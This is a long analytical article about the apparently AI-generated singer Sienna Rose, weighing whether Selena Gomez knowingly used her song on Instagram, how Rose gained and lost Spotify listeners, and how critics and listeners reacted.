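The BBC reported that several of Rose's songs appeared to be credited to Broke, an independent American label that has turned viral artists such as bbno$ and Ndotz into chart acts. Rolling Stone made the same connection, according to Headphonesty. Broke's website didn't list Rose among its artists.

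It did list Haven, a British dance act whose song "I Run" disappeared from streaming services in late 2025 after record-industry bodies issued takedown notices. The BBC reported that Haven had made it with an AI clone of the singer Jorja Smith's voice. A new version with human vocals later reached the UK top ten. This history makes the credit more interesting, but it doesn't show that Broke created Rose. Whoever delivers a recording to a streaming service supplies the label credit, which can be wrong. Broke may have made the songs, or licensed or distributed them for somebody else.

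Nostalgic Records, by contrast, listed Rose on its website. Its biography called her "London-based" and "not just a performer, but a storyteller of the heart", and contained very little beyond the city that reporters could check. The BBC contacted both labels and had received no reply from Broke when it published. Eastern Eye later reported that neither label had explained who she was.

No public evidence has settled the question since then. In September 2026, RouteNote still described the project's operator as unidentified. No one is known to have made an admission about Sienna Rose like the one in The Velvet Sundown's biography.

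## Whether Gomez knew the singer was AI

As of December 2026, neither Gomez nor anyone speaking for her is known to have commented publicly on the song or said why she chose it, whether she thought Sienna Rose was a real woman, or why the music disappeared. In May 2026, the online magazine Air Mail wrote that Gomez removed the song after commenters noted that Rose seemed not to exist, but it quoted nobody on her reasons.

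The claim that Rose "fooled" Gomez is an inference by the press. Consequence wrote in a subheading that Rose's music "has already fooled Selena Gomez", but in the article's first paragraph described one track as "seemingly fooling" her. The A.V. Club's writer also hedged, asking who would have guessed that Rose was AI-generated and answering, "not Selena Gomez, it seems". Both writers based the claim on Gomez's post and assumed that a professional singer wouldn't knowingly use an AI act's song. That is a reasonable guess, but neither had confirmation from Gomez.

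"Fooled" also implies that Gomez believed Rose was human, but Gomez may never have thought about it. People who pick a slow song to accompany photographs don't normally ask whether the singer is human.

### What people could have known on 12 January

When Gomez posted, people outside the project could suspect that Rose's songs were AI-generated but had no confirmation. Stereogum dates the speculation to 2025. The Star wrote that Rose had faced such allegations since 2024, but that depends on the doubtful earlier date for her debut. The suspicion doesn't seem to have spread far. Ahmed, the X user who drew attention to Gomez's choice the next day, thought that hardly anyone knew. A news search for Rose on the 12th would probably have found very little, since the first major articles and Deezer's findings came two days later.

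Since September 2025, Spotify had encouraged artists to disclose their use of AI, but it left the decision to them. Stereogum noted that Rose's biography didn't mention AI. The Star quoted a TikTok user who found the lack of an AI label on Spotify frustrating.

It is less certain whether Instagram showed an AI notice beside the song's credit. No report on Gomez's post describes one, but no reporter wrote that they had looked for it. If there had been a notice, Ahmed or the journalists who followed him would very likely have mentioned it, because it would have been the simplest proof available.

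In November 2025, Deezer described itself as the only streaming service that detected and clearly tagged fully AI-generated music. But anyone who looked up the song there on January 12, 2026, probably saw an untagged album page, because the only warning Stereogum found two days later was on a different album.

The A.V. Club thought Rose was about as obvious as an AI artist could be, citing the generic name and album covers, vaguely new-age song titles, hollow production, repetitive songwriting and a biography that read like ChatGPT's work. But its writer already knew the answer when making this list. Plenty of human singers have bland album covers and overwritten biographies, and these look suspicious mainly to someone who has just learned that the singer is probably fake. The biography was also on Spotify, so someone who chose the song inside Instagram might never have seen it.

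Gomez could more easily have known that AI acts existed and were becoming popular. Townsend (2025), in *AI-generated track hits number one in Billboard US singles chart*, reported in November that Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" was at the top of Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. By then, Billboard had identified at least five other AI acts on its charts in recent months, including Xania Monet, which had reached number three on a gospel chart. A working musician would almost certainly have heard some of this. But Gomez could have known about AI acts without realizing that Sienna Rose was one, unless something about the song made her suspicious.

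### Whether listeners can hear the difference

Coverage of AI music often includes the claim that 97% of people can't tell it from human music. The figure comes from an online survey of 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, which Ipsos conducted for Deezer (2025) in October 2025. Participants listened to three tracks, two AI-generated and one human, and tried to say which were fully AI-generated, which Deezer reported that 97% failed to do.

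In *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, the Verge editor O'Brien explained that participants failed the test unless they judged all three tracks correctly, so the 97% includes people who got two right. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* was still reporting in August 2026 that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference, which isn't what the test measured.

Only 3% of listeners labelled all three tracks correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had tossed a coin for each one. The most likely reason is that people tend to assume music is made by humans. If listeners heard no difference and called any track human four times out of five, their chance of correctly labelling both AI tracks and the human one would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, which is very close to the actual result.

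The figure may also include participants who heard a difference but lacked the confidence to act on it. With only three tracks, the result could depend heavily on which ones Deezer or Ipsos chose. A score for each track would help to settle the matter, but Deezer's announcement doesn't give these scores or name the tracks. Deezer also had an interest in an alarming number, since it promotes its own detector as the solution.

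Another answer in the survey also suggests that people tend to assume music is made by humans. Of the roughly 6,800 participants who used streaming services, 58% believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25% weren't sure.

In a more informative experiment, *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil gave listeners pairs of songs, one AI-generated and one human. The AI songs were ones that Suno users had posted on Reddit, not ones the researchers had made for the experiment. The human songs came from a collection that independent musicians had recorded by 2019, before Suno existed.

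Each participant judged two random pairs and two pairs of similar songs in the same genre. A fifth pair tested whether people were paying attention by setting the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against an AI song whose first line said it wasn't a human song. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept the 308 who knew the Beethoven, identified it correctly, and had never heard any of the other songs.

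When these listeners picked one song in a pair as the AI song, they were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 53% on the random pairs, which is statistically no better than guessing. They scored 66% on the similar pairs, and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics. It's easier to hear an odd voice or a strange mix when the songs are otherwise alike.

These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which participants said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. By design, none of these answers was correct, so participants identified the AI song in only about 34% of all answers.

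With other factors held constant, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those who had played for less than a year. People who already knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't. Years of formal musical education showed no such benefit. Written comments about the vocals, the sound and technical matters such as audio quality were more common with correct answers, which suggests that the better listeners noticed these things.

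Gomez has recorded music since she was a teenager, so she might do better than most people in this test. But the researchers asked about playing an instrument, and singing professionally may not bring the same advantage. Her task was also harder. The participants knew they were listening for AI, had a human song for comparison and spent about three minutes on each pair. Gomez, or whoever picked the song, had no human song to compare it with and, as far as anyone knows, no reason to listen for AI.

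The AI songs in the experiment dated from February 2025 or earlier, and Scientific American noted that a more advanced version of Suno was available by the time the results came out. Rose's songs are newer. If Suno produced them, as Pex's detector predicted, they may well have come from a later version and been harder to recognize as AI than the songs the Brazilian listeners heard.

Training helped much less in an experiment that used only melodies. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training. A small model trained on one composer's vocal melodies wrote some of them, the composer wrote others, and the rest were model output that he had revised. Participants had to say which of the three kinds each melody was.

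With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. The participants did about that well on the AI and mixed melodies, and better on the human ones, identifying 45% correctly. None of the melodies had a singer or studio production, which provided the main clues to AI songs in the Brazilian experiment. This suggests that trained musicians recognize AI music more by how a recording sounds than by its tune, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

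None of these studies tested Rose's songs or put participants in Gomez's position, but they weaken the argument that she must have known because she is a musician. Experienced listeners make many mistakes even when they are trying to spot AI music, and they would presumably make more when they aren't.

### What Gomez had said about AI

Gomez had made at least two public remarks about AI and music, both in 2023. In August, a fan account posted a clip of an AI imitation of her voice singing part of "Starboy", a 2016 song by The Weeknd, whom she had once dated. The caption asked in Turkish what people thought of the cover. Gomez replied "Scary", NECN reported.

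She spoke about AI the following month at a conference on music and health that Universal Music Group organized with Thrive Global, a wellness company. First Curiosity's *It Terrifies Me, To Be Honest* reports that she was on stage with the heads of both companies, Lucian Grainge and Arianna Huffington. "It terrifies me, to be honest, the whole AI thing," she said, but she didn't think it could ever replace what a human can write. She credited the rapper Lil Wayne with the idea that no other human is like you. The News International also quotes her as saying that nobody in her field wants to feel a need to "lean on a computer" to tell their story.

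These remarks make it less likely that she knowingly chose an AI singer. But they were more than two years old by January 2026, and many people's views of AI changed in that time. They were also about somewhat different things. The "Starboy" clip copied her own voice without her involvement, which could frighten someone who doesn't object to synthetic voices that imitate nobody. At the conference she was talking about how artists express themselves, and she didn't say she would refuse to listen to or share AI music.

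The remarks also have no bearing on whether she could recognize it. Being afraid of AI music doesn't help a person hear it.

### Why the song disappeared

Gomez may not have known that Rose was AI-generated and removed the song when she found out. A member of her staff may have chosen it. She may have known and not minded until people objected. Or the song may have disappeared for a reason unrelated to AI.

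An unrelated cause is the least likely explanation. It would have to have happened in the one or two days after the post, just as people began to ask whether Rose was real. Even if the song had been certain to leave Instagram's music library at a random time that year, the chance of that happening in a given two-day window would be about one in 180. Rose's operators could have withdrawn the song, as they had withdrawn her older albums from Spotify, but they would have been removing one of her three best-known songs just after it had reached the largest audience it was ever likely to get. Gomez could also have changed the music because she preferred another song, though this requires the same coincidence in timing.

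If Gomez chose the song herself, the timing of its removal doesn't show whether she knew that Rose was AI-generated. She would probably have removed it within a day or so if she had just found out, or if she had known all along and just learned that people minded. Keeping the photographs and changing only the music makes sense in both cases.

The public discussion around the time the song disappeared is slightly more useful. Ahmed wrote the earliest known post connecting Gomez with the AI claim, and he presented it as news that nobody knew, without accusing her of anything. The A.V. Club criticized her on Wednesday 14 January, the latest day on which the song could have been removed. Air Mail also describes commenters pointing out that Rose didn't seem to exist, which is information as well as a complaint. This fits Gomez learning something new slightly better than it fits her giving in to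 pressure. But the comments under Gomez's post would be the best evidence, and no report quotes them, so there may have been angry ones from the start.

The 2023 remarks also count against the idea that Gomez knew and didn't mind, as does some research on how people respond to AI music. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies in which Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. When people listened to a song, they rated it just as highly if they thought it was AI-generated, but they were 15 to 25% less willing to endorse AI music, even when they enjoyed it. This suggests that Gomez could have disliked AI in principle and still liked this song, but that she would have been only somewhat less likely to share it if she had known it was AI-generated.

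She also had more to lose than an ordinary listener. Her post displayed the singer's name to hundreds of millions of followers, and musicians were already arguing publicly about AI acts. Someone who knew Rose was AI could have foreseen the reaction and chosen one of the many other slow love songs on Instagram. But people sometimes misjudge how the public will react, so this isn't conclusive either.

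The possibility that a staff member chose the song is harder to assess, because it would leave almost no public trace. Celebrities with very large accounts often have help running them, and Gomez has had it. In April 2022 she told *Good Morning America* that she hadn't been on the internet for four and a half years. Her Instagram account had stayed active throughout, so somebody else must have been doing at least some of the posting. Her comments on other people's posts suggest that she had returned by 2023. It is not known who assembled the Golden Globes pictures. Consequence acknowledged that her team might have removed the song, but didn't mention that they might also have chosen it.

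If a staff member was involved, that person, like Gomez, could have been unaware that Rose was AI, or could have known and not cared. Gomez's 2023 remarks would then be weaker evidence, because they express her views and not the staff member's.

Gomez's silence after Consequence wrote that Rose had fooled her is not good evidence that the story was true. She has corrected the press before. Uproxx's *Selena Gomez Speaks Up About Rumors* describes how, in 2023, the entertainment site Hollywood Life posted on Instagram about speculation that her song "Single Soon" was about The Weeknd, and Gomez commented, "Couldn't be more false." But she couldn't answer every story about herself, and she had little to gain by answering this one. To deny it, she would have had to say that she had used an AI singer knowingly, or that somebody else runs her account. Confirming it would have been embarrassing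 and would have kept the story in the news.

Most likely, whoever chose the song didn't know that Rose was AI-generated, and Gomez or her team removed it after finding out. There was no known AI label, the major articles hadn't appeared yet, and most people assume that a singer is human. It is less likely, but possible, that whoever chose the song knew. If an assistant picked it, Gomez may never have heard of Sienna Rose before the questions began, and then it would be wrong to say that she mistook Rose for a human singer.

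## Whether the post made Sienna Rose popular

Free Malaysia Today's *Is singer Sienna Rose real or just really good code* (2026) credited Gomez's post with "further amplifying her visibility". LaineyGossip invited readers to imagine the boost it had given the song. Neither gave a figure. The post probably won Rose some listeners, but she almost certainly had a large audience already, and much of her growth in January came after the song was no longer attached to the photographs.

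There is better evidence that Gomez made people wonder who Rose was. The BBC wrote that her post took interest in Rose's identity "to a new level", and Rolling Stone and Stereogum both described it as reviving an old argument. The timing is consistent with this, since the first major articles appeared two days after the post.

Rose's three songs on Spotify's chart were also a reason to write about her that week. Ahmed's post on X opened with them and mentioned Gomez second, and Consequence put the chart in its headline. The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust had both made the news because of their numbers. Reporters would probably have written about Rose eventually, but Gomez's post led them to do so sooner and gave the story a famous name.

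### Listener counts from January to September

Rolling Stone and Consequence each published a count of Rose's monthly listeners on 14 January, the earliest known. Monthly listeners are the people who played an artist on Spotify in the last 28 days. NME's headline on 17 January gave her nearly three million. RouteNote (2026) checked the count again in September.

| Date in 2026 | Monthly listeners | Source |
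|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 2.6 million | Rolling Stone |
| 14 January | 2.7 million | Consequence |
| 17 January | almost 3 million | NME |
| 18 January | more than 3.1 million | VOI |
| 21 January | more than 3.2 million | The Star |
| 29 January | more than 4.2 million | Handy |
| September | about 438,000 | RouteNote |

The figures in two undated reports fall between the last two January figures. iMusician embedded a TikTok video in which the South African outlet Newsroom ZA gave 3.4 million, and LaineyGossip reported nearly four million. Pex, which was advertising its AI detector at the time, gave the highest figure. RouteNote wrote that Rose had only approached four million at her peak, but its figure and Pex's differ by about 5%, which is too little to matter here.

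A count published on 14 January presumably covered the 28 days from 17 December to 13 January. Gomez posted on 12 January, so 26 of those days came before her post. This doesn't prove that Sienna Rose had this audience before the post, because a sudden rush of listeners on the last two days could in principle account for most of the total.

For the post to have supplied half of Rose's 2.6 million Spotify listeners, 1.3 million people would have had to go to Spotify and play Rose within two days. That is as many as had liked the post by the 14th. Hearing the song on Instagram didn't count, since Spotify counts only plays on its own service. If a tenth as many people had played Rose on Spotify, they would have been 130,000 people, or 5% of Rose's listeners.

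The growth over the following days also suggests that Sienna Rose already had an audience. The count rose by about 500,000 between 14 and 18 January, or 125,000 a day. If it rose at the same pace on the 12th and 13th, it was about 2.35 million when Gomez posted, though this is only a rough guess. A count from before 12 January would be much better evidence, but none of the reports includes one.

The later counts are more informative about the weeks after the post. Rose's monthly listeners increased by about 1.6 million from 14 to 29 January. Some people in the first count must have dropped out of the second, so at least 1.6 million people were in the second but not the first. Anyone who played Rose between 1 and 13 January would have been in both counts, so these people must have played her on or after 14 January, when the song was already gone from Gomez's post.

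Some listeners may have heard the song in Gomez's post on 12 or 13 January and looked it up later. Others may have followed a news story that Gomez had partly prompted. But few can have seen the credit on her photographs and gone straight to Spotify.

### The chart places

It is harder to tell when the songs entered the Viral 50, Spotify's chart of fast-spreading songs. Ahmed's post of 13 January is the earliest known record of all three songs on the chart. If Gomez's post put them there, it did so within about a day.

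Gomez's post may have put Sienna Rose's songs on the chart. The chart favored sudden rises, so a post by someone with hundreds of millions of followers could move a song quickly. The post could most easily explain the place of "Where Your Warmth Begins". It's a much less convincing explanation for "Into the Blue" and "Safe With You", which Gomez hadn't used. Her followers would have had to find Sienna Rose and play or share her other songs enough to lift them too, all within a day.

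The United States edition of the chart for 10 and 11 January would show whether all three songs were already on it. If they were, the post didn't put them there, although it could still have moved them up. None of the reports gives their positions for those days. Most likely, at least two of the three were on the chart, or close to it, before Gomez posted.

Newsroom ZA also reported that two songs were on the global Viral 50. It gave a count of 3.4 million listeners, so it was probably writing after 21 January, a week or more after the music was removed from Gomez's post. The songs may already have been on the global chart for some time. If they were new to it, the worldwide press coverage is a more likely cause than an Instagram post that no longer had music.

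### One song against another

Rose's total listener count isn't enough to separate Gomez's influence from everything else that was happening to Rose in January. Comparing "Where Your Warmth Begins", which Gomez used, with "Into the Blue", which she didn't, could work better because both songs had the same singer, the same recommendations and much of the same publicity.

Suppose "Where Your Warmth Begins" went from 20,000 plays a day in the week before the post to 60,000 in the days after it, while "Into the Blue", which Gomez did not use, went from 50,000 to 100,000. If the first song would also have doubled without the post, it would have reached 40,000 plays a day, and the other 20,000 would be a fair estimate of what the post added. If both songs had doubled, there would be no sign that her choice of song mattered.

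The estimate of the post's effect could be too low if followers of Gomez who liked "Where Your Warmth Begins" went on to play "Into the Blue". It could be too high from 14 January, when articles began naming "Where Your Warmth Begins" as the song she had used and curious readers may have played it first. The estimate is therefore most reliable for 12 and 13 January, before the major articles appeared. It is also valid only if the two songs were growing at a similar pace before the post.

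The post's effect on Rose's popularity can't be measured from the coverage, because none of it includes a play count for "Where Your Warmth Begins" on any date. Spotify has the daily figures for both songs, and so does whoever runs Rose's account, since Spotify shows artists their own plays.

The two play counts for "Into the Blue" both date from after the post. The BBC reported more than five million plays on 17 January, and Agustin reported more than 6.5 million about a week later. The difference of 1.5 million works out to a little over 200,000 plays a day. Both writers rounded down, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 85,000 to 285,000 a day. Even the lowest rate is nearly twice the song's daily average since its release.

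"Into the Blue", the song Gomez didn't use, was doing very well in late January, and it may have been doing well before her post too. At the highest pace, 285,000 plays a day, it would have gained about 1.4 million plays in the five days from 12 to 16 January. That leaves at least 3.6 million of its five million plays from before Gomez posted, unless its daily plays were even higher in those five days than in the week that followed.

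### Where else the listeners came from

Spotify's recommendations are the best explanation for Rose's early audience. The BBC quoted an X user who said that Spotify recommended Rose within two days of their starting to listen to Olivia Dean. Rolling Stone had quoted the same X post on 14 January, so Spotify was recommending Rose to this user by then, and quite possibly before Gomez's post. Other listeners also said that Spotify recommended Rose after they listened to Dean, and LaineyGossip reported that some said the same about Norah Jones.

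Glenn McDonald, a former data engineer at Spotify, told Rolling Stone in 2025 that streaming services were moving toward AI-driven systems that can choose songs by the characteristics of their audio. Older methods relied more on what groups of people listened to, so a singer first needed some fans whose habits the system could learn from. A system that compares audio can place a new song beside Olivia Dean's songs because it sounds like them. This would help an act like Sienna Rose, which had never played a concert and had released dozens of similar songs in ten weeks.

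According to iMusician, recommendation systems are more likely to suggest a song to new listeners when people stream, share and save it. Rose wouldn't have needed a famous supporter to start this process, although a burst of plays from Gomez's followers could have strengthened it.

The anecdotes can't show what share of her audience found her through recommendations, because people complain online about strange recommendations but rarely post that they found a singer by searching for her name. Spotify gives artists a breakdown of where their plays come from, such as searches, playlists and recommendations. Rose's operators could settle the question by publishing hers.

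TikTok probably mattered more after the post than before it. iMusician says that "Into the Blue" went viral on social media but gives no date. Its article, written some time after the story broke, also found that Rose's first traces on social media were only two weeks old. LaineyGossip noticed that her TikTok account had only recently begun posting regularly. Her own videos could hardly have built an audience in December. Other users may have set videos to her songs earlier, but none of these reports covers that.

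Articles about a singer who may not exist also gave curious people a reason to listen to her. The BBC suggested playing "Under the Rain" or "Breathe Again" to hear the hiss, and The Star quoted a TikTok user who responded to the theories about Rose with "I just listened to her and I am heartbroken." A reader who tried one song on 15 January and never returned would have stayed in the monthly count until about 11 February, so press coverage could raise the figure for weeks without winning Rose many fans.

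iMusician thought that bots, programs that play songs automatically, were likely behind the early activity. It offered no evidence about Rose. Fraud is common in AI-generated music, so the suspicion isn't unreasonable, but her figures don't look like the kind of fraud that Agustin describes. He quotes Clovis McEvoy, writing for the World Intellectual Property Organization, who says that fraudsters now spread a few thousand plays over each of a great many songs because millions of plays for an unknown artist attract attention. Rose's plays were concentrated in a few conspicuous hits. Plenty of real people also described finding her on Spotify, so bots can't be the whole explanation, even if they gave her a start.

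### The Velvet Sundown's audience

The Velvet Sundown is a useful comparison because accounts of its rise mention no celebrity who used its music. The band appeared in June 2025. *AI-generated rock band covertly gains 500,000 Spotify listeners*, a DeepLearning.AI forum summary of an Ars Technica report, described an audience of more than half a million within weeks of the band's first two albums. By then, people online had found flaws in its pictures and lyrics and had been unable to find any trace of its four members.

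Exposure didn't drive the band's listeners away at first. iMusician gives a later figure of more than 850,000 listeners and mentions reports of about 1.4 million at one point, while Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025) refers to a million. If the highest number is right, the band's audience nearly tripled while people argued about whether it was real. Rose's audience grew by about 60% between 14 and 29 January.

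The percentages don't rule out an effect from Gomez, because a small audience is easier to triple than a large one. They do show that an AI act can gain hundreds of thousands of listeners through recommendations and then add more through the scandal. Rose's audience seems to have grown in much the same way in January, on a larger scale. But some of the publicity about Rose came from Gomez's choice of song, so Gomez should get some credit for the listeners it brought.

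Consequence predicted on 14 January that Rose's numbers would fall as more people learned the truth, as it said had happened to The Velvet Sundown and Xania Monet. They fell after another two weeks of growth. By September she had lost about 90% of her peak audience and was down to about a sixth of the 2.6 million that Rolling Stone had reported, so she had lost most of the audience she had before the post as well as the people who came out of curiosity.

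The decline may have happened because Spotify began sending listeners to other artists instead of her, because people stopped listening once they knew she was AI, or because viral hits ordinarily fade. Spotify's restrictions on recommending AI Personas probably explain little of it, since the company only planned to start showing the badges in mid-September.

Gomez's post probably brought Rose a modest number of listeners directly and a larger number through the news coverage. It didn't create her audience, and it is unlikely to have put all three songs on the chart.

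### What the songs earned

Estimates of Rose's earnings differ by a factor of seven. The BBC put her royalties at about £2,000 a week. The Post Millennial's *Fake AI singer on Spotify has nearly 3 MILLION listeners*, which drew on the British newspaper Metro, puts her earnings at more than $2,500 a day. Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?* gives a figure of £2,000 a day.

The figures of £2,000 and "over $2,500" look like the same number in different currencies, since £2,000 is about $2,670 at the exchange rate in the BBC's article. Somebody probably confused a week with a day, but it isn't clear who, so the amounts need checking against the number of plays.

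iMusician repeats earnings estimates for other AI acts by the ticketing company Seat Pick. An act called Blow Records made about £123,000 from 45 million Spotify plays in 2025, and another called Biscuit Beats made about £68,000 from nearly 25 million. Both work out at roughly £2.70 per thousand plays. Seat Pick presumably applied a standard rate, so this is an assumption about what Spotify pays, not a record of payments.

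At that rate, earning £2,000 a week requires about 740,000 weekly plays. Rose had around three million monthly listeners at the time of the BBC's article, and each must have played her at least once in 28 days. That makes at least three million plays, or 750,000 a week. The BBC's estimate would be right only if almost nobody had played a second song, so the real income was probably higher.

To earn £2,000 a day, Rose would need about 740,000 plays a day, or nearly 21 million in four weeks. On 29 January, Handy put her total plays at more than 20 million, apparently counting everything since her first release. Almost all of those plays would have had to come within a single month, which seems unlikely because she already had millions of listeners by mid-January. She may have earned closer to £2,000 on her busiest days, but that figure is too high as an average.

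If each listener played two or three songs a month, three million listeners would have brought in about £4,000 to £6,000 a week, before any distributor or label took its share. Gomez's direct contribution would have been small by comparison. If 130,000 people had gone from her photographs to Spotify and played the song twice each, those plays would have earned Rose's operators about £700.

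## How critics and listeners reacted, and whom they blamed

Few critics wrote much about Gomez. The A.V. Club published the harshest of the early articles, but it criticized her in only one sentence, saying that somebody with a real career in music should be "slightly more careful about platforming the AI facsimiles" that endanger the art form. It then criticized the public for consuming AI art "without question".

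The BBC was kinder: after quoting people who had worked out for themselves that Rose was AI, it added that, to be fair, many others had fallen for her songs, including Gomez. LaineyGossip couldn't fault anyone for not checking whether the singer was human, and mentioned that "even" Gomez had used a song. Agustin also grouped celebrities with ordinary listeners as people Rose had fooled. All three treated Gomez as one more person who had made an easy mistake, although nobody has confirmed that she chose the song or thought the singer was real.

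### Spotify took most of the blame

Stereogum noted that Spotify had promised to clean up AI "slop", a common insult for low-effort AI output, and wrote that the company wasn't "doing a great job". James Pero of Gizmodo suspected a technical problem and saw Rose as evidence that Spotify might not be able to identify which AI music to take down.

Stereogum overstated what Spotify had promised. In September 2025 the company announced rules against imitating real singers without permission, a filter for spam uploads, and a way for artists to disclose their use of AI. It didn't ban AI-generated music. Rose wasn't known to imitate any particular singer's voice, and 45 tracks in ten weeks is few compared with the thousands that spammers upload. She probably broke none of the new rules, so the fault lay more in the rules than in Spotify's enforcement.

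Two people quoted in The Times objected instead to the way Spotify put Rose in front of listeners. The English composer Michael Price called her "sickening" and a striking example of how listeners trust streaming services to choose music by real musicians. Glenn McDonald, the former Spotify data engineer, said that Rose "represents much more" than "just one AI artist" because of her promotion "in the same space as real music". Their charge is more serious than leaving her songs online, because a person who hears Rose when a playlist runs out hasn't asked for her.

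According to Eastern Eye's summary, Spotify responded that it neither promotes nor penalizes songs because of how they are made. Price and McDonald objected to exactly this equal treatment, so the response doesn't address their criticism, though the policy may be even-handed.

LaineyGossip's writer suspected that Spotify was deliberately pushing out human artists, who want royalties, in favor of AI acts, which don't need to make a living. But Spotify also pays royalties to the people who operate AI acts, and Rose's operators were apparently earning thousands of pounds a week. Spotify would save money only if it owned the recordings or paid less for them, and nobody has shown that it does either with Rose's.

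The criticism continued into February, when Frantz's Los Angeles Times commentary *Spotify needs to start labeling AI-generated music before it's too late* compared Rose with Dean, who had just won the Grammy for best new artist. None of these critics blamed Instagram, which had supplied the song to Gomez.

### Dismay, and the use of a Black woman's image

The BBC collected reactions from listeners who had been enjoying the songs. One wrote on Threads, "Please tell me she's real," and a Bluesky user was disappointed because the music "isn't BAD". Others criticised the songs themselves. The broadcaster Gemma Cairney wondered on BBC Radio 4 whether some of the soul was missing from this soul music.

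The poet and critic Kadish Morris made the most developed case against the Sienna Rose act itself in *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?* (2026), an essay for the British magazine The Nerve. She objected that an anonymous creator had first presented the singer as a white redhead, then switched to a Black woman when the first image didn't attract enough listeners. She wrote that African American communities created soul and R&B while facing oppression, and that the genres depend on authenticity. She found it "maddening" to see the genres turned into code.

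Morris's explanation of why the operators changed the pictures is the most likely one, but she can't be sure because they have never commented. Nobody knows the operators' race either. If they were Black, part of the objection would no longer apply, because a Black songwriter who invents a Black singer isn't borrowing anyone else's identity. The complaint that somebody tried different faces until one sold would still apply.

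SZA, a leading artist in Rose's genre, R&B, had a wider version of the same worry. She told i-D magazine in March 2026 that AI imitation was "happening disproportionately with Black music" and asked why she was already hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that she was also offended by the "stereotypical struggle music" that AI produces. Her remarks weren't about Rose in particular, but she described a pattern that went beyond the striking case Morris saw.

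### "Once you know"

The Bluesky user who thought the music wasn't bad also agreed with a remark that "once you know then it sounds soulless". People may have missed a flaw until they knew what to listen for, or the knowledge itself may have spoiled the song.

An experiment can separate these explanations by playing everyone the same music and varying only what they believe about it. Daniel Shank, Amy Belfi and colleagues did this in *AI composer bias* (2023), telling some people an AI had composed an excerpt and others a human had. The label didn't affect how much people liked electronic music. The researchers suspected that electronic music sounds machine-made anyway, so they tried again with classical excerpts. This time people liked the music less when they believed an AI had composed it.

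Rose's ballads are probably closer to the classical excerpts, since people expect a soul singer to be a person. But the experiment was about composers, and learning that there is no singer may matter more to listeners than learning that there is no composer.

In the University of Dayton experiments, by contrast, believing that a song was AI-generated made people less willing to endorse it but didn't reduce their enjoyment. Unlike the people in such experiments, Rose's fans liked her songs before they found out she was an AI singer, and some of their dismay was probably at having been deceived.

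Given the experiments, calling a song "soulless" is weak evidence about its sound if the listener already knows that AI made it. The TikTok music critic Elosi57's account is better evidence. The critic told the BBC about liking a song, sensing something "uncanny valley" about it, and only then looking at Rose's profile. That order suggests that some people could hear a flaw, although it relies on the critic's memory.

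Listeners can reasonably experience a song differently once they know it was made with AI. Many people hear a love song as one person's account of a feeling. If nobody had the feeling, they have lost something they valued, even though the song sounds the same. Morris makes a related point when she writes that people build memories and a sense of themselves around particular songs, and that with AI they can't know "who or what could be soundtracking" their lives.

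Public opinion was turning against AI music before Rose became famous. Luminate, an entertainment-data company, found that net interest in the use of AI to make music fell from -13% to -20% between May and November 2025. Net interest is the percentage of people with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one. About a third of the people surveyed were indifferent. If everyone else took a side, -20% means that roughly 43% were negative and 23% positive, and 3.5% of people switching from positive to negative would account for the whole drop.

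The survey asked about both fully generated songs and partial uses of AI, such as AI-written lyrics. People disliked fully generated songs more. Luminate didn't ask why opinions had changed. Audrey Schomer, who wrote its report, suggested that musicians' campaigns might have had an effect, and that young people's fears about jobs might be making them tired of AI in general.

### Should Gomez have checked?

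The A.V. Club's sentence about Gomez implies that people with very large followings should check what they share, that Gomez could have checked, and that sharing an AI song takes attention and money away from human musicians. If all of that is true, she deserves some criticism even if she didn't know Rose was AI.

The argument that Gomez should have checked who the singer was is that a mistake on her account reaches hundreds of millions of people, while looking up a singer takes her or her staff no longer than it takes anyone else. In her defense, people don't normally have to investigate the makers of everything they use in public. LaineyGossip pointed out that, until very recently, nobody would have thought to check whether a musician was human. The song also came from a library that Instagram had licensed, and a user might reasonably suppose that somebody had checked its contents.

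Customs can change quickly, though, and by January 2026 AI acts had been appearing on Billboard's charts for months. Gomez, a musician with 400 million followers, had more reason than most people to notice. She arguably had a light duty to check, perhaps by quickly looking up any singer she had never heard of. It's hard to justify more than that for background music, because a bad song choice can't injure a follower the way a bad medical or investment tip can.

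### What a check would have found

A quick look at Rose on 12 January would have raised suspicions, but it almost certainly wouldn't have settled whether she was AI-generated. The free tool that lets anyone scan a playlist for AI music didn't go online until 11 June (Deezer, 2026).

Even a magazine that looked into whether a singer was AI got it wrong. In May 2026, GQ interviewed Slime Dot, supposedly a young R&B singer from Las Vegas, who had shared a picture of herself with the rapper Drake. She denied being an AI artist, and GQ presented the interview as "debunking the AI rumors". According to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*, published in July, GQ later added a note conceding that Slime Dot was an AI avatar but insisting that the talent behind the music was "undeniable". GQ knew about the rumors and could question whoever was speaking for the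 act, while Gomez, as far as anyone knows, had heard no rumors about Rose.

Two independent websites did better than GQ. SoullessMusic, a database of suspected AI acts, rated Slime Dot "almost certainly AI" based on three tracks and how often she releases music. SlopTracker, which tests individual songs, put the chance that Suno had generated her song "Fully" at 95%. Neither result is proof, and Graeme Fulton, who created SoullessMusic, accepts that the site will sometimes accuse a human musician even though he reviews submissions by hand before listing an artist.

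But Gomez didn't need the proof a magazine needs before it says in print whether a singer is real. She was choosing background music, so she could have dropped the song on suspicion alone and used another, and Rose's missing past was reason enough to do that.

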